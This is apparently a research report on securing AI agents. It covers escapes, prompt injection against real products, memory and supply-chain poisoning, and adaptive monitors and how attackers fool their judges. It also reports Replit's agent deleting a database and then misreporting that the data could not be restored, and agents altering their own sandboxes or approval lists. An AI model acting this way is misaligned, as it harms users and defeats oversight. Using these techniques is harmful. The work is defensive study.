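The reply is hard to refute with incidents alone, because after any escape an investigator can point to a route that lacked a working check. In a fairer test, the designers would state in advance which parts they trust and which routes they have covered, and capable models would then attack the system. Alhindi's experiment meets the first requirement. But its model was weak by 2026 standards, its script tried only the calls each attack needed, and neither the model nor the script searched for kernel flaws. The prototype also ran on an emulated computer, in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover.

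The OpenAI incident involved far stronger models, but they escaped through an ordinary package service, so it doesn't show how they would have fared against a small, verified kernel. The incident also can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents would try to escape. In OpenAI's later tests, running the models with the public product's instructions and harness could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

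Even if no model could break the kernel, an agent might still get around a limit through another program. Agents need package services, browsers and email for much of their work, and each of these is a large program that can act on an agent's behalf. The operator has to trust every program that an agent can use this way, as well as the kernel.

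## Which attack vectors to cover first

No operator can put a check on every program and data source at once, so some attack vectors have to wait. The ones to cover first are the critical ones, and four questions help to identify them:

1. Who can use the vector?
2. What authority does the attacker gain through it?
3. Can the operator undo the harm?
4. Does a known control reduce it?

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of attacker by their access. Someone who controls outside content only has to write a web page, email or support ticket that the agent later reads. A supply-chain attacker has to tamper with a package, plug-in or tool listing, and an insider already has privileged access. According to the survey, the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous in an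 agent that can write to a database. A vector can therefore be much more serious for one operator than for another.

An operator can undo some harm, such as by restoring a deleted file from a backup or cancelling a stolen key, but nobody can recall a leaked customer list. Whether any control helps against an attack affects when to address it more than how dangerous it is. If no control helps, the operator can still remove the capability that the attack needs, for example by giving the agent no long-term memory.

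Simple counts can give a different order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that misinformation is among the most common problems in OWASP's incident records. Much of it, however, is model error with no attacker involved. A count of papers reflects what researchers chose to study. A count of blocked attacks favours those that are easy to recognise. In the simulation by Ali and colleagues, for example, layered rules stopped every request for another organisation's data but fewer than half of the memory-poisoning attempts.

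### How the published lists came about

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications puts agent goal hijack first. OWASP (2025) says more than a year of research and review went into the list, and its review board included experts from Microsoft, the Alan Turing Institute and NIST, the US standards institute. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real case for six of the ten entries, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack, but none for abuse of identity and privileges, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures or exploitation of human trust. Their announcement doesn't describe a scoring method, so readers can't tell how much less urgent the contributors considered memory poisoning, at number six, than tool misuse, at number two.

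OWASP's list for language-model applications in general has a clearer method. For the edition published in August, OWASP (2026) collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The security company ReversingLabs reports that 6,639 of these had enough detail to sort. Cyber Security News reports that a vote among practitioners counted for roughly 75 percent of the ranking and the incidents for 25 percent. Prompt injection came first. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the next three as disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency and the supply chain. Excessive agency means the software has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs.

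The Frontier Model Forum names prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromise of the tool supply chain as three key attack vectors. The list draws on discussions with security experts and is not ranked. The Forum's brief treats a compromised tool as two threats, because it can run malicious code and also feed hostile text to the model.

Government guidance gives less detail on which attack vectors to cover first. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), a US cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, a page from the New Zealand centre, says the guidance covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as from attackers. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*,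 a law firm's summary, reports that the guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks. That recommendation ranks tasks rather than vectors, but it bears on two of the four questions, because an agent on a low-risk task has little authority for an attacker to misuse and any harm is easier to undo.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning mainly helps operators name threats, and it doesn't show which threat to deal with first. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang checked their own categories against it. The Frontier Model Forum considers NIST's general security frameworks still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent.

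### Dangerous combinations

Two popular rules of thumb are based on the agent's capabilities rather than a ranking of attacks. One is the researcher Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, one planted instruction can make it fetch the data and send it out.

The Frontier Model Forum applies this to an email agent that receives a stranger's message telling it to forward private mail. The operator can stop the attack by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, restricting which parts of the inbox it can reach, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each option makes the agent less useful in a different way.

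Each of Alhindi's invoice agents followed Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which limits nearly the same three capabilities. An agent with all three needs a person to approve its actions, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

Neither rule covers everything. In 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its user had told it to change nothing. It then invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, this case involved no attacker and no planted text.

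All the rankings and the Forum's brief put planted instructions at or near the top, and several of these sources recommend limiting what an agent can access instead of relying on the model to resist. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw on one another. The Forum's brief uses Willison's trifecta, and experts from Microsoft and NIST helped review OWASP's list.

### Eleven attacks on real products

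*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, including Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and several coding agents. A table in the paper marks which of five security principles each attack violated.

| Principle | Attacks marked |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Protection of the trusted parts from tampering | 2 |
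| Allowance for human error | 2 |

The paper's descriptions of the cases differ slightly from the table. They also list the attack on ChatGPT's memory under excess privilege, which would bring that category's total to seven, and they list the attack on the code editor Cursor under complete mediation and tampering as well.

The paper finds that all eleven attacks violated information flow, but this is weak support for starting with data-flow rules because the paper uses the term broadly. For one attack on the coding agent Devin, it counts the agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source as a violation. By that standard, every successful prompt injection violates information flow. All eleven attacks began with planted text, so the result was almost certain from the start.

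The selection is narrow too. Ten of the eleven cases come from one researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which is also one of the affiliations on the paper. None of the cases involves a malicious package or skill, or a forged message between agents.

Eight of the eleven attacks gave the attacker private data or credentials, and none moved money. For an agent that holds secrets, these cases support limiting outgoing data early, but they provide no evidence about payments.

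### What researchers have catalogued

Truong-Le and colleagues sorted their 284 distinct attacks into eight classes. A paper can contribute to more than one class.

| Attack class | Distinct attacks | Share of attacks | Papers, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interfaces | 70 | 24.7% | 21 |
| Prompt injection | 57 | 20.1% | 38 |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | 18.0% | 17 |
| Memory and document stores | 34 | 12.0% | 21 |
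| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 8.5% | 10 |
| Hidden backdoors | 19 | 6.7% | 14 |
| Multi-agent systems | 18 | 6.3% | 12 |
| Goals and planning | 11 | 3.9% | 4 |

Tool attacks are the most numerous, but prompt injection appears in more papers than any other attack vector. Even so, well under half of the papers cover it. The two rankings differ partly because variants of one trick count as a single attack, no matter how many papers study them. Papers on tool interfaces contribute an average of 3.3 distinct attacks each, compared with 1.5 for papers on prompt injection.

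The ranking also depends on where the boundaries between classes are drawn. An instruction hidden in a tool's description is a tool attack in this scheme, although many engineers would call it prompt injection. The two people who coded the sources recorded 280 and 251 attacks, and 164 of these matched. They disagreed about the class of 34 of the 159 matched attacks that both classified. Only 13 attacks separate the top two classes, so a second team could easily reverse their order.

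The counts don't measure how common or severe attacks are in practice, but an operator can use them as a reminder of what to look for. For example, skills and the supply chain make up nearly a fifth of the catalogue but don't appear among the eleven attacks.

Chu argues that more severe attacks receive less research. In Chu's survey, only 9 of 144 classifications (6.3 percent) went to attacks that unfold over several sessions or lie dormant and that target multi-agent systems, the wider software ecosystem or governance. Chu considers these attacks the most severe, but that is a judgment, since the survey has no measure of severity. Chu also names long-term memory corruption among the severe, neglected threats, although the survey's own grid puts memory in a different layer, outside the neglected area.

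### Incident records from 2026

Records of real incidents would be the natural way to decide which attack vectors to cover first, and 2026 was the first year OWASP considered its incident data good enough to affect a ranking. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection, which ranked first, would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

OWASP says fewer clean exploits reach a public database because teams "fight injection hard". That is plausible, but the same records can't confirm it, and people could make the same argument about any threat with few recorded incidents. Another possible explanation is that incidents are often recorded by outcome rather than by attack route. EchoLeak began with planted text and ended with leaked data, so a classifier limited to one category might file it under either.

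The weighting also makes the voters' top choice hard to overtake. Suppose the vote and the incidents each gave a score from 0 to 1. If prompt injection scored 1 on the vote and 0 on incidents, its total would be 0.75. An entry that scored 1 on incidents would still need a vote score above two thirds to overtake it.

Another 2026 OWASP report, on the state of agentic AI security, gives a different impression. In its headline about the report, Help Net Security blames prompt injection for most failures in production. This is based on OWASP linking prompt injection to six of the ten categories on its agentic list. That count doesn't measure the share of incidents involving prompt injection, because one category may contain a hundred incidents and another only two.

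The same report counts security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in a product. The workflow platform n8n had 57, Claude Code 22, AutoGPT 15, Dify 13 and Roo-Code 11. Of these 118 advisories, nearly half are for n8n and 33 are for the two coding agents, Claude Code and Roo-Code. Coding agents make up a larger share of the projects that OWASP tracked, 28 of 53, and Help Net Security calls them "the epicenter". Advisories record flaws that somebody found and published, whether or not anyone exploited them, so a project with careful maintainers and many outside testers may have more advisories than a less secure project that nobody examines.

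Smaller collections can include incidents that aren't attacks on agents. OWASP's round-up for January 1 to April 11, 2026 lists eight major incidents, according to the website Claw Times. In at least one, a breach of Mexican government agencies, the attackers used Claude as a tool.

None of these sources gives incident rates per agent in use or per task performed, so nobody can use them to work out how likely a deployed agent is to suffer a given kind of attack. They are more useful for showing that an attack has happened and what it reached, which is enough to answer some of the four questions for a particular agent.

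### A local coding agent

A coding agent on a developer's computer, like the Claude Code and Codex set-ups that Gore tested, reads project files, tickets and web pages, and it also runs commands and installs packages. Strangers can write much of what it reads, and it acts with the developer's access to files, keys and cloud accounts. Version control can restore damaged code, and the developer can replace stolen keys, but a leak of code or customer data can't be undone.

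For this agent, the first attack vectors to cover are the supply chain and unexpected code execution, which rank fourth and fifth on OWASP's agentic list. A malicious package can work without manipulating the model, because its code runs as soon as the agent or the developer uses it. In March 2026 an attacker stole the credential used to publish LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to language models, and released two versions with a backdoor. The bad versions were available for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads. The number of compromised computers may be much lower, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

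The publisher of the tool server postmark-mcp released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line that sent users' data elsewhere, so a check at installation might not have caught it. Operators can pin package versions, review updates, and use an operating-system sandbox to limit file access and outgoing traffic. The sandbox deserves priority because it restricts both a hijacked agent and a malicious tool, but it has to enclose the whole agent. LiteLLM runs in the software around the model, so a sandbox that covers only the agent's commands might not contain it.

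Attacks on the control itself matter a great deal here, though OWASP's list has no separate entry for them. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, so planted text could lead it to add an attacker's commands to the list of those that ran without approval. A flaw in OpenAI's Codex, made public in 2025, let the agent's own output change the boundary of its sandbox. In Cursor, a 2026 flaw let attackers change the conditions under which approved commands ran, and the allowlist then automatically approved the harmful result. Before adding any rules, the operator should make sure the agent can't rewrite them.

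Prompt injection is still nearly as high a priority. In one of the eleven cases, a malicious ticket led Cursor to leak secrets from the project and cloud credentials from the user's computer. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the ticket tool or let the agent run everything automatically. Many developers do this because constant approvals defeat much of the purpose of an agent.

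### A payments assistant

An agent that pays bills, like the one in AgentDojo's bank, needs its attack vectors covered in a different order. Anybody who can send a bill can get the agent to read their text. The agent can move money and change the account's password, and a completed transfer may be impossible to reverse. It can't run programs, so unexpected code execution hardly applies. The supply chain still matters, but an operator can review a short, fixed list of tools much more thoroughly than everything a coding agent might install.

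Goal hijack and tool misuse therefore remain the top priorities. Allowing payments only to known payees reduces both here, using the rule from Yu and colleagues' tests.

This rule depends on the stored record of known payees and the person who decides about unfamiliar ones, so those are the next things to protect. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier's payment meets the company's policy, and a finance clerk trusts the report and approves a fraudulent payment. Memory poisoning is sixth on the agentic list and exploitation of human trust is ninth, but for this assistant, defenses against them come right after the payee rule.

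The rules of thumb also work better for coding agents than for payments assistants. A typical coding agent has all three of Willison's capabilities, so the trifecta correctly flags it. A payments assistant that reads strangers' bills and makes payments, but has no access to private data, has only two. A thief who only wants money doesn't need private data, so the assistant could satisfy Meta's rule without human approval and still pay the thief, unless the operator counts access to the bank account as access to private data.

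| Entry on OWASP's agentic list | Local coding agent | Payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack and tool misuse (1 and 2) | Just below the top | Top, with a payee rule available |
| Supply chain (4) | Top | Lower, if the tools are few and fixed |
| Unexpected code execution (5) | Top | Hardly applies |
| Memory poisoning (6) | Depends on what the agent stores | Directly after the payee rule |
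| Exploitation of human trust (9) | Lower, if a sandbox sets the limits | High, because people approve the exceptions |

These rankings are judgments based on the four questions, and a different agent design would change them. For example, a payments assistant with a general-purpose command tool would have most of the coding agent's problems as well as its own.

### The dispute over memory poisoning

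The sources disagree most about memory poisoning.

| Source | Place of memory poisoning |
|---|---|
| OWASP agentic list | Sixth of ten |
| OWASP language-model list, 2026 | No entry of its own |
| Frontier Model Forum | One of three key vectors |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, by attacks | Fourth of eight classes |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, by papers | Joint second of eight classes |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | One of eleven cases |
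| Chu | Among the most severe threats |

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources counted different things. The language-model list covers many applications that store nothing between conversations. Incident records probably miss some cases, because the harm can come weeks after the planting. Chu explains that the planting looks like an ordinary write to memory and the harm begins with an ordinary read, so the log of a single session never shows both.

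Memory poisoning ranks high on the four questions for any agent that keeps memories and acts on them. Outsiders can do it. One attack in Chu's survey planted its entries 98.2 percent of the time, although the attacker could only send the agent queries. That figure doesn't measure how often the entries later caused harm. The attacker gains whatever authority the agent has when it recalls the entry, which may be more than the agent had when it stored the entry. The damage is hard to undo because few published controls repair a poisoned memory.

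The case for covering memory early is weakest in its evidence on controls. An operator can stop outside content from writing to memory, or record each entry's origin and refuse to base payments on entries from strangers. Both controls follow from established security principles, but nobody can say how well they work without a benchmark for attacks that carry over between sessions. Switching memory off removes the vector completely, but this may become harder to accept because, according to Sotiropoulos, developers increasingly use memory to adapt agents without retraining the model.

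## How controls adapt to tasks and to new attacks

An agent's work keeps changing even after an operator has covered the most pressing attack vectors. A coding agent that fixes a bug today may publish a release tomorrow, and the two jobs need different permissions. Adaptability is a control's ability to change its decisions when the task, the context or the known attacks change.

An adaptable control can change what it allows from task to task, whereas a permissive one allows many actions whatever the task. An adaptable control might allow payments while the user is paying bills and deny every payment while the user only wants a summary of the week's email, so it can be stricter than a fixed rule most of the time. Adaptability is also unrelated to the "adaptive attacks" described earlier, in which the attacker adjusts. Whether a control is adaptable doesn't determine whether it can withstand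 such an attack.

A fixed rule can allow an action after one request and block it after another. The bank rule that Yu and colleagues tested, for example, allows payments to anyone the user has named. Other systems change the rules or permissions themselves.

### Three reasons to adapt

Controls need to adapt partly because tasks differ. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent needs to send email when the user says "email Alice an update", but when the user asks for a summary of unread messages, the same tool gives a planted instruction a way to send data out. A single policy that allows everything any task might need therefore allows too much for most tasks. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that hand-written policies "quickly become inadequate" because agents change their plans as they learn new facts.

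Another reason is that fixed rules block some legitimate work, as a small experiment shows. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that runs on a separate computer and checks who sent the user's message and whether that person may take the requested action. For AgentDojo's bank, the gateway allowed payments only to a fixed list of known payees. Without the gateway, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash each resisted all 20 attacks and completed every task when nobody attacked. With it, the attacks still failed, but both models' task completion fell from 100 to 80 percent because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

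On this test the list lowered the score and had no measurable benefit. But a single blocked payment moved the score by 20 points, so the score seems to be based on about five tasks. Under attack, the models also requested seven actions that the attacker wanted, including two password changes, and the gateway blocked all seven. Twenty attacks per model are also too few to rule out a success rate as high as 14 percent.

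Controls also need to adapt because attacks change. This matters less for rules on actions than for filters that look for suspicious text, since rewording an email doesn't get a payment past a rule that limits who can be paid. New rules are needed when an attack takes a route that no existing rule covers, as when OpenAI's agents turned a package service into a message board.

### Moving a threshold

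The simplest way to adapt a control is to change how much risk it allows. When Ali and colleagues lowered the risk threshold in their simulation, the policy engine stopped more attacks but also denied more legitimate requests, because the lower threshold didn't help it distinguish between the two.

In AgentTrust, rules decide on each action first. A language model judge then reviews the action and can make the verdict stricter, but only if its stated confidence is above a threshold. In an earlier version without this threshold, adding the judge raised the false alarm rate from 2.3 to 9.0 percent. Yang tested the version with the threshold on 630 actions that resembled what the rules were written for. The rules alone let through 6.1 percent of the dangerous actions. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge cut this to 0.9 percent, and false alarms stayed at 2.1 percent.

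Yang set the threshold by hand, and the right value depends on which model is the judge. When each model judged the same actions on its own, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 19.7 percent of the harmless ones and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 1.1 percent, so an operator who changes models has to tune the threshold again. The reported gains also come from the best setting for each data set, so a setting chosen in advance may do worse.

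The arrangement did badly on less familiar traffic. On the 189 held-back actions, the rules wrongly flagged 22.4 percent of the harmless ones, and the judge couldn't correct these errors because it could only make decisions stricter. The rules and judge together scored about 78 percent, against about 85 percent for a strong judge alone. Yang therefore recommends letting the judge lead on such traffic, so the operator has to recognise when the traffic has changed.

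### A policy for each task

Conseca, a system from Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, writes a new policy for every request:

1. The developer decides which context to trust. In the prototype this includes the user's name, the date, known email addresses, and the names of files and folders.
2. A language model reads the request, the trusted context and the tools' documentation. For each tool, it writes down whether the agent may use it, with which arguments, and why.
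3. Ordinary code checks every action against this policy. If it denies one, it gives the agent the written reason, so that the agent can try something else.

The policy model never reads the body of an email, so instructions planted there can't change the policy. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. It bans deletion, which the task doesn't need. But a policy written for one task can still block part of that task. This one would block a reply to an urgent message titled "Server down" because the subject line doesn't contain "urgent".

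Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and ran each set-up five times.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, bans only deletion | 12.2 |
| Fixed, bans every change | 0.0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

Conseca was about as useful as the loose fixed policy, and it was safer in the one attack tested. A planted email asked for all messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded to a certain employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. However, one planted email is weak evidence. The agent also could not have completed any task under the strict fixed policy, because every task required some change.

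Tsai and Bagdasarian name two basic limits. The policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and a model that reads only trusted context can't foresee actions that depend on untrusted content, such as those needed to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

### Changing permissions during the task

Progent handles requests of that kind by revising the policy while the agent works. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's weekly to-do email says:

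1. A language model writes an initial policy from the request. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the three tools this requires.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting posts to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it, it proposes adding permission to send email.

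Before a proposed change takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the old policy with the new one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one denied. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed tool calls can therefore shrink but not grow, whatever the model proposes. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

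The change in step 3 takes effect immediately, while those in steps 2 and 4 wait for approval. Steps 2 and 4 both expand the policy because of something in an email, so the solver can't determine which is legitimate, and whoever approves expansions has to decide.

The team tested several ways of handling approval in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeed |
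|---|---|
| No control | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the policy and every expansion | 0% |

Progent's headline result is 1.0 percent, which the paper presents as the worst case, with a careless user. In that set-up every expansion went through, so the solver stopped nothing and the protection came from the policies that the model wrote. The result of zero assumes a careful reviewer who never grants unrestricted payments and rejects any malicious address. That reviewer would have little to read, since only 6 percent of updates were expansions.

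On ASB, another set of planted attacks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

### Per-task policies and fixed rules compared

Yu and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo's banking suite with the same tasks, attacks and agent model they used to test NOMOS, their own system of fixed rules compiled from a written policy.

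| Control | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS, fixed rules | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Sixteen attacks succeeded against Progent. Twelve were in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill but didn't name the payee, and the other four were in tasks that asked for a refund. The policies couldn't restrict the payee when the request didn't specify one, as in the earlier bill-payment example. Progent lost utility because its policies were sometimes too narrow for the tasks they were written for.

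This comparison is weaker evidence for fixed rules than the table suggests. Yu and colleagues developed NOMOS and also wrote the bank policy behind its rules. They could test only Progent's automatic version, because its public code contains no hand-written policies. The same 26-billion-parameter model acted as the agent and wrote Progent's policies, and Shi and colleagues had found that protection varies with the model that writes them. With only 16 tasks, the difference in task completion without an attack (62.5 against 70.8 percent) could be due to chance, but the 15-point difference under attack is too large for that.

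Progent's developers, Shi and colleagues, report a lower attack success rate of 1.0 percent across all four AgentDojo settings. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier version of the Progent paper reported a utility loss of about three percentage points. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which also promotes its own system, reports a utility loss between those two teams' figures and a higher attack success rate than either. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Progent reduced successful attacks in the four settings from 47.0 to 11.5 percent and completed tasks from 82.7 to 78.2 percent. The teams used different models and counted results differently. Shi and colleagues left out two attack goals that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, and they corrected AgentDojo's faulty scoring of one Slack attack.

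Open-ended tasks are harder for this approach. In the AgentDyn benchmark, the agent discovers what to do as it goes. When there was no attack, the agent completed 53.3 percent of tasks undefended and 6.7 percent with Progent, according to figures that Hempel and colleagues take from the benchmark's developers. Such tasks need many expansions, so the outcome probably depends on how readily the approver grants them.

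### Sending unclear cases to a judge or a person

A control can also keep its rules unchanged and send the cases they don't settle for review. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that combines rules, a model-based check and manual review. Its policies can allow an action, deny it or send it for review, depending on the agent's identity, the arguments of the tool call and what happened earlier in the session. Operators can use the record of past decisions to refine the rules. The paper reports no measurements of attacks stopped or tasks completed.

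Kairos adds a delay. Its policy sorts each action in three steps:

1. If an explicit rule forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the action, such as the recipient or the command, come from trusted sources, and any secret data in it may go to that destination, the monitor releases it.
3. Otherwise the monitor holds the action, and the agent carries on working.

The monitor applies a held file change to a copy that only the agent can see. If the agent sends a request that would change something elsewhere, the monitor holds the request and returns a stand-in reply. When the agent asks for information, it needs the real answer before it can continue, so a judge has to decide at once. In the tests this judge was a separate language model, but it could be a person.

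Delaying a decision can provide information that separates two actions that look identical at first. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an online setup guide that tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts. The monitor holds the change. When the agent then saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out Alice's private key, but the policy blocks it. The judge now has evidence that it lacked at installation, and it discards the script.

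With GPT-4.1 as both agent and judge, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1 percent of tasks, about as many as with no control. In those runs, the policy decided 83 percent of actions without the judge, and the judge wrongly refused only one of the rest.

When the team instead refused every unclear action, security did not measurably improve, but task completion when there was no attack fell to 42.7 percent. This is stronger evidence that strict rules block legitimate work than Kodathala's five or so tasks. It also shows that the judge mainly restored usefulness.

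Holding an action can keep an agent from finishing its task when later steps depend on that action. In AgentDyn, Kairos cut successful attacks from 37.8 to 1.7 percent and barely reduced task completion when there was no attack. But under attack, completion fell from 55.5 to 37.1 percent. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 percent of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent. The team ran each set-up once. Because the benchmarks only simulate tools, the experiments tested the monitor's decisions but not the virtual machine meant to contain the agent.

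### Learning from past decisions

AgentTrust also tries to turn threats that its judge finds but its rules missed into new rules. This works for threats with a fixed signature, which the rules can then catch without calling the judge. An error in such a rule would affect all later traffic, so the rule needs checking before use.

Reusing the verdict on the most similar past action works poorly for threats that depend on intent. When Yang tried this on 98 actions, it was right about 58 percent of the time, roughly the same as always giving the most common verdict. Restricting it to the closest matches never raised its accuracy to 95 percent. The harmful and harmless versions of a command are often each other's closest match, so the lookup returns the wrong verdict for them.

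Yang had more success when the judge read the similar cases and then decided for itself.

| Past cases shown to the judge | Accuracy on the 98 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The judge's own past verdicts | 72% |
| Cases with correct labels | 79% |
| Cases on which two judges had agreed | 84% |

Giving the judge its own past verdicts helped little and made one category worse, because those verdicts included its mistakes. Storing a case only when two judges agreed raised the share of correct verdicts in the memory from 70 to 97 percent, but it excluded 38 percent of the cases. Both judges were Anthropic models, so they may share some errors. Yang treats the 79 percent as a ceiling, but the judge scored higher with the filtered memory. The gap is about five verdicts on 98 actions, so it may be chance.

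Yang then replayed 30 simulated streams of 1,500 actions each, with both kinds of learning switched on. The share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50 to 44 percent, and accuracy on the cases that depend on intent rose from 71 to 80 percent. Overall accuracy rose only from 84 to 85 percent. The system never blocked a harmless action outright, although it could still attach a warning or send the action to a person.

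The replay used recorded verdicts, and no attacker changed tactics in response to the new rules. It shows that the system can catch threats its first rules missed, but not that it can keep up with an attacker who adapts.

### What an attacker can influence

Most of these methods base their decisions on information that a fixed rule doesn't use, and an attacker may be able to influence some of it.

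| Kind of adaptation | Reason it answers | New input an attacker could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a threshold | Denied work, at the price of missed attacks | None if a person sets it, but a judge's confidence depends on what it reads |
| Writing a policy per task | Tasks differ | Context that the developer trusts, such as file names |
| Updating permissions during a task | Tasks differ, and honest work needs new permissions | Tool results that the policy writer reads, and the requests that the approver receives |
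| Holding unclear cases for a judge or person | Fixed rules deny honest work | The evidence shown to the judge or person |
| Learning from past decisions | Attacks change, though only simulations support this so far | The stored actions and verdicts |

When Conseca's developers trust more context, the policy fits the task better, but an attacker has more places to put text that the policy model will read. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address is long enough to contain an instruction. The prototype also treats file names as trusted, which could cause the same problem wherever a stranger can choose one, for example by sending an attachment.

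Progent limits the damage by splitting each update into two steps. The model first decides, without reading the tool's result, whether an update is needed, and it reads the result only if it is. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks on the updates, including an automated attacker that revised its text, while automatically approving every expansion of permissions. They report only marginal increases in successful attacks. But narrowing permissions needs no approval, so planted text might still cause the model to remove one that the task requires.

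Kairos provides the clearest evidence that an attacker can influence the judge. When an automated attacker rewrote its text over six rounds, 8.8 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 percent without a control. The attacks succeeded on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Hempel and colleagues expect an attacker who knows the judge to succeed more often. An operator can explicitly forbid some actions, and the judge can't override that refusal, but the tested policies contained no such rules.

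A system that learns may carry an attacker's influence into later tasks. If hostile text causes both of AgentTrust's judges to reach the wrong verdict, that verdict enters the memory and can lead to more wrong verdicts on similar actions. Zhang and colleagues propose a design that limits this kind of damage. One component adjusts how much personal data each task may use, based on the results of earlier tasks. A separate firewall checks everything that goes in or out, using fixed rules that the learning process can't change.

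## How an adaptable control can stay predictable

A control is predictable if its operator can say in advance what it will allow and deny. Otherwise, the operator can't promise a customer that no payment above €500 will go out, or work out how much a hijacked agent could cost. Adaptation makes a control harder to predict because the version that handles next week's payments may differ from the one the operator has read.

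### What predictability means

A control can be deterministic, always giving the same input the same verdict, and still be unpredictable. Suppose a language model rewrites a payments assistant's rules every night, using the day's payments, and ordinary code enforces them the next day. Today's verdicts are repeatable, and an operator can work them out by reading today's rules. But nobody can say whether the assistant will be able to pay a new plumber next Tuesday, because next Tuesday's rules don't exist yet.

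A language model may be deterministic if its randomness is switched off, but an attacker can still get a different verdict by changing a few words, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out. A control that uses randomness can still be partly predictable. If it picks one payment in ten at random for a person to check, the operator can't predict which payments it will hold but can predict roughly how many.

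A predictable control can still be wrong. One of the airline rules that Yu and colleagues tested in NOMOS came from the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The airline's policy lets these passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights, but the rule blocked that too. All 15 refusals in a sample were attempts to change only the cabin, and the policy clearly permitted at least four of them. Anyone who had read the rule could have predicted all 15. Predictability also doesn't depend on strictness, since a control that allows everything is as predictable as one that denies everything.

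When a control can change, an operator may want to foretell any of these:

- **The single decision:** whether the control will allow a particular action.
- **The worst case:** the most harmful thing it could ever allow.
- **The direction of change:** whether a later version could allow something that today's version denies.

With the nightly rewriting, the operator knows the single decisions until midnight. Nothing limits the worst case or the direction of change.

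### Whether a language model can be the monitor

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a language model makes a poor reference monitor because it has no exact specification, so nobody can prove that it follows the intended policy. Older systems rely on deterministic code, or on cryptography whose chance of failure has a known bound under a stated assumption, but a language model provides neither determinism nor such a bound.

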